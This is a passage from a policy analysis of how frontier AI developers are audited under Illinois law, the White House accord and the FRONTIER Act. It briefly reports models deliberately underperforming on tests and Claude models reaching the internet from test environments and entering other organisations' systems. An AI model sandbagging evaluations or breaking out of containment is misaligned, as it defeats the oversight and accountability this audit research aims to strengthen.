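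But NetChoice overstated how much a compliance audit needs. If a framework requires staff to put a fixed set of questions to every model before release, an auditor can compare the list of releases with the test logs. Accountants already have general standards for examining non-financial claims, including rules on evidence and documentation. Those standards don't help an auditor judge whether the questions were good, but Illinois doesn't require that judgment. The lack of AI-specific standards would matter for vaguer promises, which are harder to audit.

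The EU's experience is also some evidence that companies will be able to find auditors. Large accounting firms took on the platform audits despite the law's many vague duties, though the results were uneven. Illinois, too, will probably have more trouble with the quality of audits than with their supply. Only a handful of developers will need one, though their auditors will need rarer skills.

Legislators responded to such concerns mainly by allowing more time and adding detail. The first draft would have started audits in January 2027, less than eight months after Edly-Allen filed it. The amended text of 19 May delayed them by a year and added the rules on competence, financial interests and security. These amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency, among others. Anthropic had also been listed as a supporter of California's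 SB 53 after legislators removed its audit requirement.

The delay may also help because audit firms are more likely to train staff and agree on methods once they can expect paying clients. California's committee assumed the same when it chose 2030. A study of the kind NetChoice wanted might well have found few qualified auditors, because no law yet required anyone to hire them. Illinois gives audit firms only about 18 months to prepare after the Act was signed, so the first audits will probably be weaker than later ones.

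NetChoice also objected to two provisions that were not in the version of SB 315 the House was considering when NetChoice testified, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text. One prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and NetChoice complained that "unreasonable" was undefined. The other was a child safety rule based on "severe emotional distress". Both are in the separate child protection bill, so NetChoice may have carried over criticisms it had prepared for that bill.

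NetChoice also called the phrase "meaningful human oversight" vague, asking whether a person would have to review every decision or every tenth one. SB 315 uses the phrase only in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cases where a model commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The Act does not require companies to provide any particular amount of oversight, so an auditor would not have to certify it. The phrase could still cause arguments about whether a particular danger belongs in the framework.

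NetChoice also warned that start-ups would suffer more than large companies, but the audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. NetChoice cited penalties of up to $3 million without mentioning that the limit for a first violation is $1 million. The House committee that received the testimony approved the bill 12 to 0 the same day.

### Federal rules and federal opposition

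Illinois enacted the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, as Levi and colleagues point out. At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, according to Capitol News Illinois. The administration's opposition does not by itself cancel a state law, but Congress could end the Illinois audits through pre-emption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one.

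Under the Act, the emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute, so that companies don't have to do the same work twice. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rules counts as complying with the Act to the extent that it meets them, and violates the Act if it fails to meet them. A company that replaces the Illinois audit with a federal one could therefore owe Illinois a penalty if it skips the federal audit.

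To qualify, the federal rules must require incident reporting at least as strict as Illinois's, though the reports need not go to the state. They must also aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and require independent audits of a developer's risk assessments and incident reporting on terms at least roughly as strict as the state's. The 11 May draft did not include the audit condition, so a federal rule without audits could have qualified, but it would have replaced only the incident reporting duties. The condition requires federal audits to cover incident reporting, although Illinois's own audits do not.

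The rival bill to shield developers from liability would stop applying as soon as the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, even if they did not include audits. SB 315, by contrast, would stay in force alongside a weaker federal law unless that law pre-empted it.

The Act similarly makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so cities such as Chicago can't add their own audit rules for them. The clause mentions only frontier models, so an Illinois city could apparently still regulate hiring software, as New York City did. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, describes the clause as a bar on local regulation of AI in general.

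The substitution clause would not preserve the audit requirement if Congress overrode state laws without requiring audits of its own. The emergency management agency could refuse to accept the federal rules as equivalent, but its refusal would have no effect once federal law had displaced the Illinois duty. A developer could then dismiss its auditor and keep only the parts of its framework that it wanted or that another law still required.

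## What an auditor of a frontier developer examines

Illinois's law lists what an auditor must report about a frontier developer but leaves the method of examination to the auditor. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed proposal so far for how to do this. Their auditor would check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep but secure access to information the company doesn't publish.

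The relevant standards include the company's own policies, the law and the industry's best practice, so the proposed audit is broader than a compliance audit. An auditor could report that a company had followed its own rules but that those rules were weaker than its competitors'.

The proposal covers four kinds of risk. People may deliberately misuse a model, for example in cyberattacks. A model may do things nobody intended, such as permanently deleting important files. Someone may steal model weights or users' data. Using a chatbot may also harm the user, for instance by making them emotionally dependent on it. The researchers judge that California's SB 53 covers information security fully, misuse and unintended behaviour partly, and emotional harm not at all.

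### Why testing one model is not enough

An auditor can assess one model accurately and still mislead people about the company. A developer may protect its public chatbot well but run in-house versions with fewer safeguards. The chatbot can also become riskier after the audit if staff loosen a filter or connect it to a new tool. Parts that are safe on their own can be dangerous when combined, and safeguards on the public product do little good if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded server.

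In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers, which are meant to catch dangerous requests, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also downgraded a verdict it had published in February. An auditor who tested only the public product would presumably have found the classifiers working.

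Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Records of how a company used its chips can reveal a large undisclosed training run. Evidence about governance, such as who wrote a safety document and under what pressure, helps the auditor decide how far to trust the document.

### Access and assurance levels

To learn what could happen if safeguards failed, an auditor needs to test versions of a model without them. The auditor may also need incident reports, decision logs, meeting notes and interviews with staff. Much of this material is sensitive, so the developer might have the auditor work on its premises or on a monitored laptop it supplies. Companies negotiating a merger already share secrets through similar arrangements. Under the proposal, if a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor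 would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

How much access an auditor needs depends on how confident the conclusion has to be. The proposal's four assurance levels work roughly as follows:

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, abilities that only skilled testers can draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
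| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Key systems in more depth, samples of test logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled, undisclosed training runs, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and any process, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties |
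| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures very uncertain. But even $1 million is a small sum for any company that Illinois's law covers. Finding enough experts and protecting the company's secrets will probably be harder than paying for the audit.

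The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for a compliance audit. At level 1, the auditor largely trusts the company's statements, and might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, and can state that they repeated the company's own tests and that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model. An Illinois audit at level 1 could easily fail to detect that a company had written good rules but ignored them.

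The researchers expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

### What companies promised voluntarily

Some companies had promised outside reviews in their safety frameworks before Illinois required them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. On external audits, some companies did much better:

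| Company | Score for external audits | What its framework offered |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Yearly outside audits of whether it follows the framework |
| Anthropic | 75% | Roughly yearly outside reviews of procedure |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks of security and safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework |
| Cohere | 25% | Outside security testing |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% | Vague references to outside expertise or review |

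These scores measure what companies promised, so a company could score highly and still hire an incompetent auditor. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, so G42's first place deserves some caution. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

Anthropic's rewritten framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps the roughly yearly review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It also adds a separate external review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and are published every three to six months. The external reviewers judge the quality of Anthropic's reasoning. They cannot have a financial interest in the company and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information,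 which comes much closer to a promise of non-interference.

Anthropic must obtain this external review in only two cases. The first is when it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the public report omits information that outside researchers would need. The second is when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, requests a review. The first case depends on Anthropic's own judgement of its model, which is also what the external reviewer would check.

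Anthropic handles legal requirements in documents separate from its better-known policy. An auditor under state law would therefore probably start with the company's compliance framework, and might never check some of the promises in that policy.

### What one review found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

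A review of procedure could have confirmed that staff wrote the assessment and that executives approved it, but it could not have shown that a qualified outsider doubted one of its conclusions. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

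The access seems closer to level 2 than level 1, but METR's review covers one section of one report. It is not an audit of whether the company followed all its rules.

Anthropic has also begun to let reviewers work inside the company. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had promised to do this, and *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the first team, from METR, a month later. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto its reports, but METR depends on the company's goodwill for access, and critics have warned of conflicts of interest.

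### One promise audited from start to finish

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis when it publicly releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The risks include those from chemical and biological weapons. This promise is less definite than one to run a particular test before release.

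Suppose the hypothetical developer replaces its own rule with this clause but still tests for biological risk with its fixed set of 2,000 questions and still treats a score above 50 per cent as dangerous. In one year it releases four models, and staff never test the third. Everything that follows is invented, but the methods are mostly those that Brundage and colleagues describe for level 2.

The auditor first turns the clause into questions they can answer from the company's records. Which models did the company release? Before each release, did someone decide whether the model was significantly more capable, and on what evidence? If they decided it was, did the company publish an analysis by release day, and does the analysis match the test results? Since the clause doesn't define "significantly", the auditor asks for the company's working definition. Managers say they mean a gain of at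 least 10 per cent on an internal measure of general ability. The auditor puts this definition in the report.

Next the auditor requests a list of releases, release approvals, raw test logs, saved copies of the models, and the version of the framework in force on each release date. The list of releases should come from the system that delivers models to customers, because the safety team's list would omit any release the team never heard about.

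The list shows four models and eleven variants made for particular customers. Because there are only four models, the auditor examines them all, along with three variants picked at random. For each tested model, the auditor regrades a random 200 of its 2,000 answers. If the company's graders had marked 2 per cent of the answers wrongly, the sample would contain at least one mistake about 98 per cent of the time, but if they had marked only two answers wrongly, the chance would be about one in five. Random sampling is good at exposing careless grading but can easily miss one very dangerous answer, so the auditor also reads every answer the graders flagged as alarming.

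In an interview, the head of testing says the third model was obviously too weak to need an analysis. The engineer who prepared the release, interviewed separately, says nobody asked the testing team about it. On the company's internal measure, the third model was 12 per cent more capable than the best earlier one, so it needed an analysis by the company's own definition.

A lawyer for the company might reply that the clause applies only to a model that the company "determines" is more capable, and that the company made no such determination. The auditor would be right to reject this reading, because it would let a company avoid the clause by never making a determination.

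The auditor then runs the questions on the saved copies. The fourth model scores 45 per cent, against 44 in the company's log, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The auditor also compares the saved copy's answers with those of the public product to check that staff tested the model they released. The third model, tested for the first time, scores 38 per cent.

The company can correct factual errors before the auditor reports the finding. The company followed the clause for three models and broke it for the third, which later scored below the danger limit. The auditor recommends that the release system block any model until a decision is on file. The report gives level 2 assurance about the biology tests and the release decisions, but no opinion on other risks or on whether the company has undisclosed models.

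### How a company can pass with a weak test

The next year the developer follows the recommendation. Staff record a decision for every model, test each one and publish every analysis on time. The auditor repeats the tests, gets nearly the same scores, and reports full compliance.

But the questions mostly test textbook facts, while a novice trying to make a weapon might need more help with practical laboratory problems. Staff also gave each model only one attempt at each question and no tools. When outside biologists let the year's best model search the scientific literature and try several times, its score rises from 44 per cent to 61. Nobody at the company can explain why the limit is 50 per cent.

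None of this breaches the clause, because the clause doesn't require a good test. Accurately repeating a bad test only makes people more confident in an incorrect result.

To avoid this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. An auditor should ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to, whether it resembles real use, and whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. They also warn that a model may deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging), and that a level 1 audit can miss abilities that take skill to draw out.

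Even the leading companies don't know exactly which tests to run. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it could not yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had shown that its safeguards against misuse were strong enough for the dangers its framework described. An auditor judging the tests would often have to help design better ones.

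### Yearly audits of models that change every few months

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) and a research paper from September together mention at least four of the company's models: Mythos 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A yearly audit could easily describe a model the company has already replaced. If the auditor finished in April, a test missed in January of the previous year would have gone unreported for 15 months.

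The rules also changed quickly. Anthropic adopted five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and version 2.2 applied until the first of them took effect. An auditor covering the whole year would have to check each decision against whichever of the six versions was in force when it was made. The August Risk Report also lists changes since the previous report to two capability thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

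One solution is to review the company continuously. Brundage and colleagues would examine slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily, such as filter settings. An audit's conclusion would lapse if the company changed something important to that conclusion. This would suit AI better than a yearly report, but there is no agreement on how large a change should cancel a conclusion.

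METR's team at Anthropic is an early attempt at continuous review by people. Anthropic compared this to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal powers, though, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Reviewers who share an office with the staff may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

Another solution is to audit a company whenever it releases a major model. A full level 2 audit takes months, so requiring one before every release would delay some models until they were nearly out of date. A narrower check could be much faster. The auditor would confirm that staff had run the required tests on the version about to go on sale, and leave governance for the yearly audit.

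The trigger for a new analysis needs to be something the company can't easily dispute. Anthropic's promise of one depends on its own view of what is "significantly more capable". The South Korean company Naver promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, according to Stelling and colleagues. Sixfold is a very large jump, and people could dispute how to measure it, but an outsider can check whether three months have passed.

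### Frameworks that the company can loosen

Anthropic weakened its best-known promise between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. The original policy included a commitment to pause if those measures weren't ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

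That argument may well be right, but an auditor can only report a breach of a firm commitment, such as "we will not release this model unless...", and not of an aspiration. The company could become less cautious and pass its audit more easily.

Other companies have also loosened their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these are counted as changes, the share falls to just under half.

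Companies often failed to explain what they had changed. When they published accounts of their revisions, the accounts didn't give readers enough information to identify 64 per cent of the material changes and their direction. For 30 per cent, the accounts didn't mention even the general type of commitment involved. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but it had removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for models that speed up AI research.

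Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify the changes, and no second person classified them independently. The models' classifications differed fairly often on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64 per cent figure is less certain than the finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them.

An auditor who reads only the current framework can't tell which rules have been loosened. SB 53 requires a justification for a material change, but that justification can leave out individual commitments. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the rule. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, though not of the change from version 2.2 to 3.0. The auditor needs every version anyway, so a yearly audit could include a list of material changes even if the company didn't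 provide one.

### Minimum standards from outside

A list of changes would show that a company had loosened a rule but would not stop it from doing so. To prevent that, someone outside the company would have to set a minimum standard, which existing laws mostly don't do. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk for companies, and for private bodies to work out how to stay below it.

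A regulator could base its minimum requirements on what some companies already promise. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The requirements could include G42's yearly outside audits and the fixed testing intervals in Anthropic's older policy. Companies could hardly call these requirements impossible when a competitor had promised to meet them, although the promise doesn't prove that the competitor kept it.

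Minimum standards for the tests themselves are harder to set. If a regulator prescribed the hypothetical developer's 2,000 questions, companies would have a reason to train models to do badly on them, and the questions might be out of date within a year. The proposal recommends keeping the goals fixed and letting the methods change. A rule might require biologists independent of the company to choose the questions each year and approve the danger limit, without specifying the questions or the limit itself.

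Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Those third parties would have the same immature tests as everyone else, but they could admit that a test was too weak more easily than the developer could, because they would have no model waiting for release.

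## Who chooses and licenses the auditors: the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

Two federal designs from 2026 differ on who decides which auditors are qualified to judge a developer's tests. Under an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September, each company picks its own auditor and nobody approves the choice. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would require the largest developers to choose from organisations licensed by a federal official.

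### Four promises

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

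- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and that keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
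- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Public companies have a similar arrangement for their accounts, except that their executives must also sign certificates. The executives who signed the accord promised what their companies would do, but nobody has to certify later that the companies did it.

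The line about hacking followed Anthropic's report of four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar testing incidents. Containment is a good subject for an audit because an auditor can check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet.

### Dates, but no standard for the auditor

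The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. (The December list names SpaceX instead of xAI. Elon Musk runs both.)

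Each company will therefore hire an auditor at least a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would check. An auditor that starts early could help the company write clear standards, but would then be auditing its own advice.

The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work. But the White House said companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Monitoring models all year is a much bigger job than reviewing controls once.

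The companies can decide almost everything else. The accord doesn't set qualifications for auditors or a standard for their work, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results. None of the December dates is for finishing an audit. A company could hire a firm in December to examine a single control, receive the report in 2029, show it only to the board, and still keep its promise about the auditor.

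Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors, and none of the six companies appears to have announced its choice by 6 December. Anthropic might cite METR, but METR has so far reviewed the company's judgements about risk more than its controls.

The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. State law may still give the promises some force. If a large developer copied one of them into its safety framework, California's SB 53 would require it to keep that promise. A company that falsely announced that an auditor had approved its controls against catastrophic risk might also break that law's ban on false statements.

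### An assessor's criticism

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the accord encouraging but objected that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Another might agree to a narrow scope that left out the main risks, and customers could mistake a good report for approval of the whole system.

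She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and have their work independently checked, with accreditation where appropriate. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so such rules would probably bring it business and might shut out small research groups without accreditation. Still, New York City's experience supports her. The city set few requirements for auditors of hiring software, and one auditor tested a tool with random numbers.

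Desai also argues that neither technical testers nor professional auditors are automatically qualified. Testers understand how models behave, while auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, so a good team would need both. But qualifications solve only part of the problem, because a developer could still choose the most lenient qualified firm.

### The case for starting voluntarily

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters after the White House meeting that "this is a start." The best argument for his position is speed. The companies promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. If they keep that promise, audit firms will gain paying clients and experience before the first compulsory audits. Lawmakers could then see which methods work before requiring them. The signatories also accepted that it might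 eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse over federal legislation, which Trump still opposed. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but noted unanswered questions. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued instead that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

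Earlier voluntary commitments are not an encouraging precedent. In July 2023, seven companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration, and four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also signed the 2026 accord. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the 2023 commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The new accord does not specify this either. Its December deadlines are an improvement, because anyone can ask in January who the auditors are.

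### How a federal official would license auditors

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would create two levels of outside review. "Large" frontier developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. "Very large" ones would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private body.

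The bill defines both groups by revenue and by spending on AI development over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue or at least $1 billion in spending. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The spending test covers companies that build powerful models before they sell much. A laboratory that earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI development would count as large after three years, but Illinois, which counts only revenue, would not require it to have an audit.

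| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Who may do it | A competent outside party with no financial interest in the developer | Only a licensed IVO |
| Main question | Did the company substantially follow its own framework? | Do its framework and practices reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
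| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the federal official, at the same time |
| Who signs | The lead auditor | The IVO's lead partner |

The official would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, its staff's technical qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts could advise on particular risks.

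An IVO could hire specialists for parts of the work but would stay responsible for all of it. An accounting firm could therefore examine a developer's controls and pay a biology laboratory to test the developer's models, which would help with Desai's concern about the mix of skills.

The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. This avoids the problem NetChoice raised in Illinois, that companies could owe penalties because no suitable auditor exists. But an Under Secretary could also keep the duty from ever starting by licensing no one.

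### What counts as an acceptable risk

A compliance auditor at the hypothetical developer would report that staff never gave the third model the biology questions. The bill's main advantage over the Illinois law is that an IVO would also have to consider whether the questions were good. If outside biologists showed that the questions missed dangerous practical skills, the IVO would have to report a weakness even if staff had followed every rule.

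The bill's definition of acceptable risk is odd, though. A developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits, and the only serious danger is an attack that would kill a million people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the attack would cost $10 trillion. The model would pass as long as the chance of an attack was below 1 in 500.

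Many people would find a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths intolerable, but this model would easily pass. A more profitable model could presumably carry an even greater risk. The definition also doesn't require a developer that already passes to take cheap extra precautions, even if spending $1 million would halve the danger. Since nobody can estimate the chance of such an attack precisely, two honest IVOs could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and that difference would often determine whether a model passes.

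The Under Secretary could narrow the gap by writing minimum requirements for assessments. Without them, a developer would have good reason to look for the IVO with the most optimistic estimates.

### Access and follow-up

The developer would have to give the IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules only if they were reasonable and narrowly drawn. The IVO would have to describe any important limits on its access in its report. The compliance auditor would also get access to staff and systems, which the Illinois law doesn't mention.

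If an IVO delivered a critical report on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to explain in writing how it would fix the problems. The IVO would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes were adequate. By 31 March, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that included that opinion. If new evidence overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

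In an emergency, the IVO would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

The developer would publish a redacted version of each IVO report, but the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the full report and the evidence behind it. Illinois officials have no such clear right. The bill is less clear about officials' access to the compliance audit. One clause gives them only a redacted report, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

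### Conflicts, licences and penalties

The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Those rules would have to cover IVOs' sources of income and include checks on their staff and leaders. The bill doesn't limit how long an IVO may keep a client or stop a developer from replacing one that criticizes it. It also doesn't specify who pays, so presumably the developer would. Unless the Under Secretary found another way to fund IVOs, one might earn all its income from three or four developers, and it could hardly be called independent of the industry.

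The threat of losing its licence gives the IVO a reason to resist pressure. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO misled officials about its plan, departed from that plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. The IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

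That rule rewards IVOs for reporting problems in writing. It could also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of, much as a16z feared that sworn officers would list every conceivable risk. Officials may not learn that an IVO was too lenient until after a disaster.

The Under Secretary could find out sooner by ordering an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and could apparently have a different IVO do it. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the official would decide whether and when to order one.

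Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. They could not sue it for carelessness alone. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one attack could bring claims far beyond what they could pay. But the bill also sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misrepresents its findings, so keeping IVOs honest would depend mostly on licensing.

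Developers could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. Refusing an IVO access to staff for 30 days could cost $30 million, ten times Illinois's maximum penalty for a single repeat violation. A company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion takes in about $185 million a day, so it could afford to refuse for a while, but the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to comply.

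The list of punishable violations contains the same kind of mistake as SB 1047. It includes a subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, though that subsection puts no duty on developers, and omits the subsections on keeping records and showing officials the full report. The government could therefore seek a court order for violations of the omitted subsections, but not a fine.

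### No officer's certificate, and no law yet

The bill's audit and verification rules don't require a certificate from any of the developer's officers. The lead auditor and the IVO's lead partner sign for their work. Adams, the invented officer who knows about the missing test, could again stay silent and see whether anyone noticed. If the company left the gap out of its summary to the Under Secretary, it could owe a daily penalty, but the bill sets no penalty for Adams.

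The IVO's lead partner would have to certify that the report was accurate and complete, and that the IVO was qualified, had no conflicts of interest, and had followed the regulations. The certificate would not be under penalty of perjury, but knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material matter is already a federal crime.

The published text is dated 22 July and has no bill number. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also included IVOs. The bill seemed unlikely to pass soon because Congress was at an impasse in September and the president opposed legislation.

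If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would stop states from imposing their own rules on audits and reporting of catastrophic AI risk. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Companies would have a single set of rules to follow, and the public would get a judgement about risk that no state requires. But the bill's rules against false statements are narrower than California's and Illinois's. They cover only a developer's reports on new or substantially modified models, its yearly disclosure of owners and contacts, and its summaries of IVO assessments. In the model reports, they ban only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate.

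### California's commission

California took up the same problem in two bills. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would create a commission to write standards for AI audits, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan planned to use AB 1405 to set up a register of auditors. SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 became law. According to Xinhua, California enacted two AI auditing laws in September 2026. They were probably the final versions of these bills, because they define an audit in terms of a company's controls, as SB 813 began to do when it was amended in July.

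The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the July version. The commission would have seven members, including two from AI businesses, an academic expert on AI safety, an accountant and the Attorney General. It would write procedures for removing auditors from the register for reasons such as misrepresenting their findings or keeping poor records.

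Unlike a federal IVO, a California IVO under SB 813 would be an auditor with the skill to judge whether a system went well beyond the legal minimum. Developers could choose whether to seek that judgement, since the bill would not require audits. It also would not make a company liable just for missing a standard.

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. That is a fair objection to such a broad commission, though working groups could supply some of the missing knowledge. TechNet, a trade association, said Ohio and Connecticut were considering different schemes and warned that companies might face incompatible standards.

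Both groups had earlier signed a letter against AB 1405 complaining that AI auditors lacked standards and professional oversight. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was a lack of rules on who could carry them out, rather than a lack of interest. SB 813 was an attempt to set those rules, and TechNet opposed it too.

### Four ways to choose

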